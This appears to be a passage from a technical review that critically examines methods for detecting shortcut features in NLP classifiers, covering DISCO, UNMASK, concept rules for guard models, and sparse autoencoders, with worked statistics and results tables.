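The paper's example is a text of three words, "a b c", with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The ranking is therefore b, c, a. Suppose that the rule's phrase is "a b" and k is 2. The top two words are b and c, but c is not in the phrase, so only b counts. The best possible order would have put b first and a second:

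agreement = (0.5 / log₂ 2) / (0.5 / log₂ 2 + 0.1 / log₂ 3) = 0.5 / 0.563 ≈ 0.89

This is a high score for a rule that includes the least important word in the text. If the two words of the phrase counted equally, the score would be 0.61. Lowering the attribution score of "a" from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the agreement to 0.99, because the measure gives little weight to words with low attribution scores. A phrase can therefore score high by containing one influential word, and its other words barely lower the score. "An awful film that" could score close to 1 because of "awful" alone.

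The agreement score also excludes texts in which the rule fails. If a phrase occurs in 100 reviews and BERT predicts the rule's label for 60 of them, the score covers only those 60.

Zhang and colleagues used the score to compare three lists. The first contains the 15 phrases with the highest coverage after the NPMI filter, the second contains the 15 with the highest coverage after the full method, and the third contains the phrases that appear in both. The local explanations came from LIME and from ExPred, which selects words as evidence before predicting and which Smit studied as a fact-checker. For MultiRC, the researchers considered only phrases from the passages.

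| Dataset | Local method | NPMI filter only | Full DISCO | Shared phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | LIME | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| SST-2 | LIME | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| MultiRC | LIME | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.912 |
| Movies | ExPred | 0.680 | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| SST-2 | ExPred | 0.779 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| MultiRC | ExPred | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.770 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules faithfully represent BERT's explanations and that the context test helps somewhat to remove phrases that correlate with a label but do not cause the prediction. These numbers do little to support the second conclusion. With LIME, the context test lowered agreement on Movies from 0.923 to 0.913 and raised it by only 0.003 on SST-2, the dataset where it removed three quarters of the candidates. The improvements with ExPred are more consistent, but the largest is 0.045, on lists of 15 phrases. They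 also say that the shared phrases do best with LIME, but this is true only for MultiRC.

The first conclusion is hard to judge because the paper gives no baseline. A score of 0.9 would be impressive if random phrases from the same reviews scored 0.3, but would mean little if they scored 0.85.

### Grading rules by explanations they are meant to improve on

A more serious problem with this comparison is that it judges DISCO's rules against attribution scores, even though Zhang and colleagues motivate DISCO by arguing that local attribution scores may fail to capture the causal relationships inside a model. If a rule and LIME disagree, the rule may be wrong, or it may have captured a causal relationship that LIME misses.

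Other researchers had already criticised this way of testing explanations. *Order in the Court* (2021) calls it "agreement as evaluation" and questions whether any explanation method can serve as the standard for grading others. It compares LIME with four other attribution methods and with explanations based on attention (the weights a model gives to different words), and concludes that a correlation between rankings does not measure the quality of an explanation. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports that attribution methods correlate weakly with one another, especially for a transformer model (the family that includes BERT). In two examples it prints, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.01 and 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A rule that agrees with one method may therefore disagree with another.

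Replacing agreement with a more direct measure would help, but which explanation ranked higher would still depend partly on the measure chosen. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), existing measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in different orders.

ExPred is an especially doubtful standard. The survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022) describes it as a pipeline whose evidence selector is trained together with the classification task. Most such pipelines need texts in which people have marked the relevant words, and Zhang and colleagues left CLIMATE-FEVER out of the comparison because it has no such markings to train ExPred on. LIME doesn't need them, so half of the comparison would still have been possible. A model trained this way learns to select words that people consider good evidence. If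 BERT relies on "because he's", a correct rule should differ from ExPred's selection, because no annotator would mark those words. High agreement with ExPred is therefore evidence that a rule looks sensible to people, but a search for shortcuts needs to find rules that usually don't.

The comparison with LIME is more useful. LIME deletes words and measures how the classifier's output changes, while the NPMI filter only counts predictions, so the two could easily have disagreed. Their agreement is some evidence that the phrases contain words that affect BERT's predictions, though it can't confirm that the whole phrase does.

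### Recovering planted phrases

Planted shortcuts give a firmer standard. Zhang and colleagues chose eight phrases for each dataset, four per label, and put them at the start of training and validation texts. Some phrases could pass for part of a review page, such as "the following comment is" for negative reviews. Others were nonsense, such as "ike hurricane october precipitation" for positive reviews. For the two datasets with queries, they added the phrases to both the query and the document. They left the test sets unchanged.

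They varied two quantities. The contamination rate is the share of inputs that contain a planted phrase, either 20% or 80%. The bias is the share of those inputs that have the phrase's label, either 60% or 90%. DISCO recovered a phrase if its final list included the rule linking that phrase to its label. The numbers recovered, out of eight, were:

| Contamination | Bias | Movies | SST-2 | MultiRC | CLIMATE-FEVER |
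|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 80% | 60% | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 20% | 90% | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 80% | 90% | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

When the planted phrases were common and the bias was strong, DISCO found all eight on every dataset except SST-2, where it missed three. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the misses or report at which step they occurred. The context test may have rejected the three phrases, since it also removed most of the ordinary candidates on SST-2.

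Bias made more difference than contamination. Across the four datasets, raising the contamination rate at 60% bias increased the total from 4 to 10 out of 32, while raising the bias at 20% contamination increased it from 4 to 22. The NPMI formula would produce this pattern even without the context test. Suppose that the two phrases of a pair share the contaminated inputs equally, and that the classifier's predictions match the labels, which are evenly split. A phrase with 90% bias at 20% contamination then occurs in 10% of inputs and scores

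NPMI = log(0.9 / 0.5) / (−log 0.09) = 0.588 / 2.408 ≈ 0.24

A phrase with 60% bias would score only about 0.06 at 20% contamination and 0.13 at 80%, compared with 0.58 when both bias and contamination are high. Many phrases with low bias may therefore have failed the first filter, in which case DISCO never tested them in other contexts.

DISCO can be right to leave out a phrase. A phrase that appears with the right label only 60% of the time is a poor guide, and a classifier that can use the rest of the text may learn to ignore it. Bastings and colleagues dealt with this by first checking that their models almost always followed the planted tokens. Zhang and colleagues offer agreement with local explanations as evidence that the models learned the phrases, but those explanations are themselves a doubtful standard. The low numbers at 60% bias could mean either that the classifiers ignored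 the phrases or that DISCO failed to detect reliance on them.

The high numbers should also be read with caution. Even the lower contamination rate is generous, since a phrase in a tenth of all texts is far more common than most phrases a person would want to find. The minimum support for Movies is only 20 reviews, and the experiment doesn't test how well DISCO detects reliance on phrases that rare. It also doesn't count false alarms, meaning rules for phrases that the classifier doesn't rely on. Two of the planted phrases for Movies, including "acceptable retrieval conditional", have three words, although DISCO's stated minimum there is four tokens. DISCO recovered them anyway, so either it split some words into several tokens or this experiment used different settings.

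### An unexplained fall of 18.8%

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that DISCO identifies all the shortcuts introduced into the training data in this experiment, with a detection rate of 100% on MultiRC, "resulting in an 18.8% regression in model performance". That detection rate is correct for MultiRC with high bias and high contamination, but at 60% bias DISCO found one phrase in eight on the same dataset.

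The fall in performance reported in the abstract conflicts with the results section, which reports that adding the phrases had minimal effect on test performance. The 18.8% figure isn't in the results text or tables, and the abstract doesn't specify the dataset, model or measure. Zhang and colleagues posted the preprint on 7 November 2024 and had not revised it a year later. The workshop paper's abstract repeats the claim word for word.

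A minimal effect is more plausible for the experiment as described. The test texts contained none of the planted phrases, so the phrases could not mislead a classifier that relied on them, and it could still use whatever else it had learned about the task. Bastings and colleagues also found only small drops in a similar situation. Adding the phrases to test texts with the opposite label could cause a large drop, but the paper describes no such test. It is best to disregard the number until the researchers explain it.

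### No competing method

Zhang and colleagues also claim in the abstract that no other method can match DISCO's ability to find planted shortcuts, but they compare DISCO only with parts of itself. They believe they were the first to extract global causal rules from a model, which left no obvious baseline. They reject one earlier method because it handles only single words, and extending it to four-word phrases would make the search too large. They exclude Wang and Culotta's method because it tries to separate spurious from genuine correlations, which DISCO was not designed to do.

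These are fair reasons not to expect identical output from another method, but they don't rule out a comparison. Any other scoring method could start from the same 350 frequent phrases on Movies, so the size of the search is not an obstacle. A method for single words could have been compared with DISCO on planted single words. Ravuru and Srivastava later compared unlike methods in another way when they evaluated UNMASK. They passed each method's features to the same procedure for correcting a classifier, then measured how well the corrected classifiers performed.

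Earlier work was available for comparison. Smit had already mined phrase rules with the same software, under the supervision of one of DISCO's authors. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) had also addressed the automatic discovery of shortcuts in datasets, but the DISCO paper doesn't cite it.

The simplest baseline is DISCO without the context test, which Zhang and colleagues assessed only by its agreement with local explanations. This baseline would have recovered at least as many planted phrases as the full method, because the context test only removes candidates that have passed the NPMI filter. To show what the context test adds, an experiment would need to include phrases that are strongly associated with a label but that the classifier is known to ignore, and count how many each version wrongly reports.

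## UNMASK: testing a rule by editing the feature out

DISCO tests a phrase by moving it into other texts, whereas UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) rewrites the original text to remove a feature without changing the text's true label. If the classifier's probability for the rule's label then falls, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relied on the feature. A feature can be anything a line of Python can check, including word overlap and length, which DISCO's search for phrases cannot find.

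The main experiments use BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, trained on MNLI and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. This is how many patterns remained after each step:

| Step | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| A language model proposes patterns | 625 | 1,695 |
| Remove patterns with similar descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| Check and repair the code | 301 | 418 |
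| Merge patterns found in the same texts | 172 | 223 |
| Test for association and pick the top ten | 10 | 10 |
| Screen for reliance | 10 | 10 |
| Edit the feature out: BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Edit the feature out: RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

### Patterns written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without labels, and asked for up to five superficial patterns per batch. For each pattern, GPT-4o returned a description and an expression that is either true or false for any input. One of the MNLI patterns has two conditions. The premise must contain an absolute word:

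`any(w in premise.split() for w in ['always', 'all', 'every'])`

The hypothesis must contain a negative word:

`any(w in hypothesis.split() for w in ['never', 'none', 'no'])`

The pattern is present if both conditions are true. Code returns the same result every time, so the same expression can count the pattern in the data, check that an edit has removed it, and later group the training data for repairing the classifier. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked each expression against its results on the batch it came from, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty expressions.

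Srivastava's earlier method, *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024), describes in plain English the kinds of text a classifier often gets wrong. It groups similar validation texts, picks the groups with unusually many errors, and uses a language model to describe what the texts in each group have in common. The model revises each description until a second language model matches it to more than 80% of the texts in the group and less than 20% of those outside. In a study of 24 people, those who read the descriptions recognised new texts from the same groups 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only examples. But a person or a language model has to apply the description to each new text, and a search that starts from errors can miss a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. DISCERN also does not test whether changing the described property changes a prediction.

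Code is more precise, but its description can mislead, so anyone judging a rule should read its code. UNMASK describes one pattern as contradictory absolute words in the premise and hypothesis. The code returns true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", so it is mostly another check for negation. UNMASK describes another pattern as a statement of existence in the premise combined with negation in the hypothesis, but the premise only needs to contain "there", "was", "is" or "are".

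Ravuru and Srivastava say that their pipeline independently rediscovers the known overlap and negation shortcuts in MNLI. This is less impressive because their prompt mentions word overlap and length ratios as examples of what an expression may measure, and GPT-4o's training data probably included papers about MNLI's artifacts. The researchers repeated the search with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and again found overlap, negation and length patterns, but the same two doubts apply. A new dataset with planted shortcuts would be a better test of discovery.

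### Odds ratios and false discoveries

The next step looks for patterns that are associated with a label. UNMASK measures the strength of an association with the odds ratio, which can be worked out for negation words from the published figures. Their coverage is 31.6%, so about 316 of every 1,000 contradictions have a negation word in the hypothesis. Their precision against the true label is 53%, so these 316 make up 53% of all pairs with the pattern. That leaves about 280 pairs with the pattern among 2,000 entailed and neutral ones:

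| | Negation word | No negation word |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 contradictions | 316 | 684 |
| 2,000 other pairs | 280 | 1,720 |

odds ratio = (316 / 684) / (280 / 1,720) ≈ 0.462 / 0.163 ≈ 2.84

The published value is 2.86, and the small difference comes from rounding. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. A rule can have a high ratio and still be imprecise. For example, sharing more than two words has an odds ratio of 3.49 for entailment, but only 39% of the pairs with this feature are entailed, compared with a third of all pairs.

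To rule out coincidences, UNMASK applies Fisher's exact test to each table. The test keeps the row and column totals fixed and calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If the labels had nothing to do with negation, the probability of finding exactly a of the 596 negated pairs among the contradictions would be

P(a) = C(1,000, a) · C(2,000, 596 − a) / C(3,000, 596)

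where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over all splits at least as extreme as the real one.

With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 such tests. If none of the patterns had any association with a label, about 26 tests would still give a p-value below 0.05. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

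p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / 516) · 0.05

It then accepts the first k results. If 40 results pass, the weakest must have a p-value below about 0.0039. This threshold is much stricter than 0.05 but looser than the 0.0001 needed if only one passes.

An accepted pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and the association must appear again in the held-out 30% of examples. UNMASK then drops patterns with precision below 35%, and those with coverage above 90% because they may be part of what the label means. The overlap rule narrowly passed both filters, with coverage of 88.5% and precision of 39%. UNMASK ranks the remaining patterns by an average of log odds ratio, coverage and precision, and keeps the top ten.

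Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, uses a simpler ranking for two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses:

score(w, l) = log count(w, l) · PMI(w; l)

Here count(w, l) is how often the phrase w occurs with the label l, and PMI is the measure used in DISCO's first filter, computed from the true labels. Multiplying by the count instead of its logarithm would rank "in the" first for contradiction because it is so common, even though only 42% of its occurrences have that label. With the logarithm, "nobody is" ranks first, and all 1,784 of its occurrences are in contradictions. This ranking takes little compute and is easy to read, but it has no significance test and can't find patterns that involve both sentences.

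### Preference data without a model

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran these first stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. It contains prompts with preferred and rejected answers. In the subset on focus, answers longer than 300 words were rejected more often (odds ratio 6.39). The phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was more common in preferred answers in mathematics (odds ratio 22.7), and section headings were more common in preferred answers to factual questions (odds ratio 2.83). In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

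The precision figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. In the safety subset, 81% of answers with more than five digits were rejected, but the odds ratio of 1.69 implies that about 72% of the other answers were rejected too. Some patterns may also be good reasons to prefer an answer. Apologetic words such as "sorry" had an odds ratio of 25.5 for preferred answers in the safety subset, where refusing a request is often the right response.

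These are all associations in the data. The researchers did not test any reward models, so the results do not show that any model prefers an answer because it contains an apology or headings.

### Removing the feature

For the classifiers, UNMASK first screens each feature on inputs whose true label differs from the one the feature suggests. If a classifier uses negation as a sign of contradiction, it should predict "contradiction" unusually often for negated pairs that are really entailed or neutral. UNMASK compares the rate of such predictions with the rate in pairs without the feature. All ten features passed this screen for both models and both tasks.

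The editing test is stricter. GPT-4o rewrites a text so that the feature's expression becomes false but the true label stays the same. The program runs the expression to check the first requirement. Qwen3-32B checks the second by labelling the edited text without seeing the intended label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback on its earlier attempts. For each accepted edit, UNMASK calculates

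Δp = P(y | edited text) − P(y | original text)

where y is the rule's label and P is the classifier's probability. The feature counts as verified if the mean of Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The test statistic is the mean of Δp divided by s/√n, with s the standard deviation of the shifts and n the number of edited texts.

These are the results for MNLI, with the patterns described as the code defines them. The probability changes are evidently for BERT, since Ravuru and Srivastava report shifts of less than three points for RoBERTa on the three features that only BERT uses.

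| Pattern → label | Odds ratio | Mean change, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words → entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Shared words over 50% of the shorter sentence → entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words → entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Negation in hypothesis → contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
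| "Never", "nothing" etc. in only one sentence → contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise → neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| "Is", "was" etc. in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis → contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" etc. in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis → contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one → contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | yes | no |
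| "All" etc. in premise, "no" etc. in hypothesis → contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

The verdicts were the same for all three random seeds of each model, but this is limited confirmation because every seed and both models were tested on the same edited texts. The nine verified features represent about three distinct shortcuts: word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. For example, any hypothesis with "no" or "none" also matches the general negation pattern.

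### The feature that failed

The last pattern in the table has the highest odds ratio, yet it failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model may not use a feature even when the data strongly associate it with a label. They are right in general, but this pattern is a poor example, because removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the verified features. The problem was that the test had only 27 different sentence pairs, and for BERT with one of the seeds it gave t = −1.64 and p = 0.113.

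Dividing t by √n gives the effect size in standard deviations. It is 0.32 for the failed pattern and 0.28 for ordinary negation (5.75/√421), which passed easily because it had 421 pairs. With about 70 pairs, an effect of 0.32 would have passed too. The paper's appendix gives the test's power as 0.34, or about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of this size. That figure is consistent with the usual threshold of 0.05, but at UNMASK's threshold of 0.01 the power is only about 0.15.

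The appendix describes the test as low-powered but the result as consistent with BERT not using the pattern. The result is just as consistent with strong reliance, since a rough 95% interval around the mean runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 2. The odds ratio is also uncertain, because the published coverage and precision correspond to only about five contradictions and one other pair in the held-out data.

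### What else an edit changes

The paper's worked example shows how hard it is to remove a feature completely. The hypothesis claims that temples in Nepal may not take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this to say that they "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The program counted the negation as removed because its list of negation words contains "can't" but not "cannot". The prompt forbids replacing a listed word with a synonym, but the check only detects words on the list. If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "no", this edit will understate how much it relies on negation.

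Other errors could make reliance look stronger than it is. A reviewer checked 50 accepted edits for MNLI and found that 45 had kept the true label. The five failures were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". But if a tenth of all edited contradictions really became neutral, a perfect classifier would lower its probability of contradiction from nearly 1 to nearly 0 for those, and the mean would fall by almost 10 points without any shortcut. The verified shifts for contradiction patterns are between 6.7 and 10.1 points. Changes in meaning could account for a good part of the smaller shifts, but they can't explain everything, because RoBERTa's predictions barely changed on some of the same edits.

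The texts also came from the training data, so the classifiers had already learned to label them correctly. Any rewording might make a classifier less certain. A control group of edits that change about as many words but keep the feature would measure this effect, but the paper doesn't report one.

When several features occur in one text, GPT-4o removes them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured shift is an upper bound on what each feature contributes. In the Nepal example, one edit removed four patterns, and the whole change counted toward each of them. For CivilComments, the researchers also ran a stricter version that removed one feature and kept the others. Nine of the ten features still passed for BERT, while interjections failed with p = 0.068.

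### Sentiment words and insults

UNMASK verified none of the 13 sentiment features it tested (5 on SST-2 and 8 on IMDB), using BERT and a single seed. The other seven features occurred in too few texts to test. The patterns were lists of opinion words, such as "superb" and "excellent", and removing them changed the probabilities by less than one point on average. This small change makes the missing control group somewhat less of a concern, because it shows that rewording a training text does not always make BERT less certain.

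Ravuru and Srivastava regard zero as the correct result. They argue that sentiment words correlate with the label because they express what the task measures, whereas overlap and negation are logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. But the editing test measures only whether the classifier needs a particular word when the rest of the text keeps the same meaning, so it can't separate good reasons for a prediction from bad ones. An IMDB review averages 231 tokens, so plenty of evidence remains after an edit removes "terrible". The result therefore doesn't mean that BERT ignores the word, although Ravuru and Srivastava write in the appendix that models "have learned to ignore" these correlations.

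The CivilComments results are a problem for this explanation. "Idiot" and "stupid" express an insult just as "terrible" expresses a low opinion, so by the same argument removing them should have little effect. Instead, removing derogatory words caused the largest shift of all ten features, 66.8 points for BERT. UNMASK lists these words as spurious, but calling someone an idiot is a good reason to label a comment toxic. The large shift may show only that BERT relies on the insult to detect toxicity, or that some edited comments were less toxic. The reviewer agreed with the label of 49 out of 50 edited comments, but the sample included only five for each feature.

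The results for identity words are more convincing. Removing terms for race, religion or sexual orientation lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points, though mentioning Muslims or black people does not in itself make a comment toxic. The pipeline found six of the eight identities that the dataset's creators had marked, missing "male" and "female", without seeing their annotations.

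UNMASK lists both insults and identity words because its formal definition of "spurious" covers any feature associated with a label, much like the strict definition of Gardner and colleagues. UNMASK prompts GPT-4o for patterns that are not essential to the task, but no later step checks whether the patterns it returns meet that condition.

### Adding a phrase and taking it away

DISCO tests whether a phrase is sufficient for a prediction when the context is neutral, while UNMASK comes closer to testing whether a feature is necessary. UNMASK doesn't fully test necessity because it measures a change in probability, and the probability can fall, for example from 0.98 to 0.90, without changing the predicted label.

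The two tests can give different results for the same word. Suppose a classifier gives the review "a terrible, tedious film" a 98% probability of being negative. Adding "terrible" to neutral texts raises their probability of being negative to 90%, so the word passes DISCO's test. Changing the review to "a tedious film that fails at everything" leaves its probability at 97%, so the word fails UNMASK's test. Both results are correct, because "terrible" is enough to produce a negative prediction but other words can produce it too.

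Conversely, UNMASK can find a feature that a test like DISCO's would reject. This would happen with the earlier classifier that predicts "positive" only if a review contains both "this" and "book". Removing "book" from "this book is badly written" changes its prediction, but adding only "book" to a text without "this" does not.

The published results for BERT on SST-2 also differ, but the two methods tested different features. Zhang and colleagues kept 17 rules, including "'in its' → positive", while UNMASK verified none of its ten patterns, which don't contain "in its". Running both tests on the same features would show how often they disagree. A phrase that passes only DISCO's test is still worth checking as a possible shortcut, since it could decide the prediction for a text with little other evidence.

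Román Jaimes makes a third kind of edit, using a language model to rewrite the premise so that the true label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the model moves the boys' trampoline indoors, which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. A classifier that uses only the hypothesis will give the same answer both times, so it can't get both right. ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, labelled both versions correctly for 63.5% of such pairs, and for 81.0% after further training on similar examples. This test detects when a classifier ignores the premise but doesn't show which phrase in the hypothesis is responsible.

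### Repairing the classifier

If the verified features are real shortcuts, reducing a classifier's reliance on them should improve its performance on data where they fail. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several ways to do this. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, on data in which every combination of feature and label is equally common. Product of experts trains the classifier together with a small model that sees only the features. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities, so the classifier gains little from learning what the small model can already predict.

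On HANS, the test set on which the overlap shortcut fails, a weighted version of product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 52.41% to 64.99%, a gain of 12.58 points. Its accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.48% and gained 4.08 points. BERT was still far from reliable on the non-entailed pairs:

| Non-entailed pairs in HANS | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|
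| Same words in a different arrangement | 9.5% | 55.5% |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words | 1.4% | 19.3% |
| Hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise | 5.3% | 34.7% |

Guessing would score 50% on each. The overall figures imply that accuracy on entailed pairs fell from about 99% to 93%, but the paper says it stayed above 97%.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from finding the right features. The researchers repeated the repair with the ten single words most strongly associated with the labels, using the unweighted method. BERT reached 60.49% on HANS with these words and 63.84% with UNMASK's features. Single words can't describe overlap, yet the repair using them achieved about 8 of the 11 points gained. The single-word result comes from one seed, and the UNMASK result comes from three seeds whose scores varied widely.

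For CivilComments, the researchers divided comments into 16 groups by label and by the identity mentioned, and reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst. Deep feature reweighting with UNMASK's groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson reported 70.1% in 2023 with groups labelled by hand. The difference is smaller than the variation between seeds, so the automatic groups seem to have worked about as well, without the expense of labelling identities by hand. Groups based on single words that had passed the same statistical tests reached 68.19%.

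The same repairs failed elsewhere. Retraining only the last layer lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points without making it more robust, and its worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by label and negation, fell from 62.07% to 37.93%. LEACE, which erases features from the model's internal representation, lowered the MNLI score by about 15 points. On CivilComments, product of experts did worse with UNMASK's features (65.96%) than with single words (69.34%). For all eight identities, the UNMASK version was more accurate on non-toxic comments but less accurate on toxic ones, so it missed more of the abuse aimed at these groups.

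The researchers also tried to repair the IMDB classifier by reweighting, using the eight features that had failed the editing test. Its accuracy barely changed (91.85% compared with 92.07%), but its accuracy on tweets fell from 78.95% to 75.28%. This result supports their advice to verify features before removing them, though only for one model and one seed.

A smaller shift after editing does not guarantee a better classifier. Retraining BERT's last layer reduced the average shift by 62%. If that figure comes from MNLI, as seems likely, the classifier became much less sensitive to the edits without becoming more robust. Its predictions may have become less confident overall, which would shrink the shifts even if it still used the same features.

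## Rules over concepts and internal features

A classifier can rely on sarcasm, a legal topic or a formal style, none of which can be identified by a fixed phrase. UNMASK's one-line expressions can count words and compare sentences, but they can't recognise sarcasm either. Rules can instead use concepts named in plain language, with a language model judging whether a text contains them. Another approach is to look for such properties in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

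### Rules with "because" and "despite"

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extract rules from language models that judge texts. They test guard models, which label prompts to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. One example is a prompt that asks how to cut off the heads of some fish the writer is cooking, which the guard model wrongly labels harmful. The method first explains this single decision:

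1. A separate language model proposes concepts that support each label, such as "distressing imagery" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the guard model towards each label. Here they are "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. A language model checks whether these words support each concept, and the method drops the concepts they don't support.

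The resulting explanation is that the prompt is harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

A second algorithm, GloVE, merges many such explanations into rules. It builds a graph with concepts as nodes and links concepts that appear on opposite sides of the same explanation. It then groups similar concepts that support the same label. A language model suggests names for each group, and a program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each concept is to imply each name. GloVE picks the name that the most concepts imply and merges those concepts into one node, which keeps their links. After several rounds, each node becomes a rule of the form "harmful if this concept, despite any of those".

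The "despite" part is an extra condition, so the rule applies only if the text contains the main concept and at least one of the opposing ones. For example, "Harmful if violence, despite cooking or fiction" would cover a violent request about a video game, but a violent request that involves neither cooking nor fiction would need a separate rule.

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that learns a decision tree over important words. The table gives the fidelity of each method's rules to the two guard models:

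| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

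GloVE did better on six of the seven datasets for Granite Guardian, but GELPE did better on five for LlamaGuard. GloVE compares more favorably on F1. On XSTest, for example, GELPE's F1 for LlamaGuard was 0.08, while GloVE's was 0.66.

GloVE's highest fidelity scores mean little. When Gajcin and colleagues left out the FactReasoner check, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on none of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. Most likely, the guard model labeled every prompt harmful and the rules labeled every prompt harmless. If so, the rule "everything is harmful" would have scored 1.00 on this dataset and beaten GloVE. On the four datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts more evenly (BeaverTails, OpenAIMod, SafeRLHF and XSTest), GloVE's fidelity is between 0.57 and 0.84.

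In another test, Gajcin and colleagues pasted unrelated text before and after each prompt. Granite Guardian's accuracy on OpenAIMod fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. They count the rules' result as robustness, but it makes the rules a worse description of the guard model because they no longer reproduce its mistakes. Someone looking for shortcuts would want to know that irrelevant text changes the model's decisions.

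Gajcin and colleagues also write that their method verifies that the concepts are causally sufficient to flip the outcome, but no step adds or removes a concept. LIME deletes words from the text, and a language model judges whether the words support the concept. The guard model may react only to "cut off", in which case "distressing imagery" is the language model's interpretation. Rewriting the prompt to keep the imagery but avoid the words would help settle this.

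### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a model such as BERT represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of hundreds of numbers. A single one of these numbers rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a much larger set. For an activation vector a, it computes

c = h(W_enc · a + b_enc)

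â = Σ cᵢ · fᵢ + b_dec

Here â is the reconstruction of a. Each fᵢ is a direction that the SAE has learned, usually called a feature, and cᵢ is how active that feature is. The function h sets most of the activities to zero. The matrix W_enc, the directions and the two offsets b are learned by minimising the average of this loss over many activation vectors:

‖a − â‖² + λ · ‖c‖

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. λ sets the balance between the two. A common variant keeps only the k most active features for each token and needs no second term.

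The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't measure whether its features are meaningful. To find out what a feature stands for, people read the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. Some features have no clear interpretation. The features also depend partly on chance. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) builds on earlier findings that SAEs trained on the same activations from different starting weights learn partly different features. A model may therefore represent sarcasm even if an SAE trained on its activations has no feature for it.

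### Unexpected pairs of features in a dataset

Researchers can use an SAE to search a dataset for associations without involving the classifier. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit, first released in December 2025, that runs each text through Llama 3.3 70B and records which of 65,536 SAE features are active anywhere in the text. The toolkit then computes NPMI for pairs of features, the same measure that DISCO uses for phrases and labels. Many high-scoring pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so it keeps only pairs in which the two features' descriptions differ in meaning.

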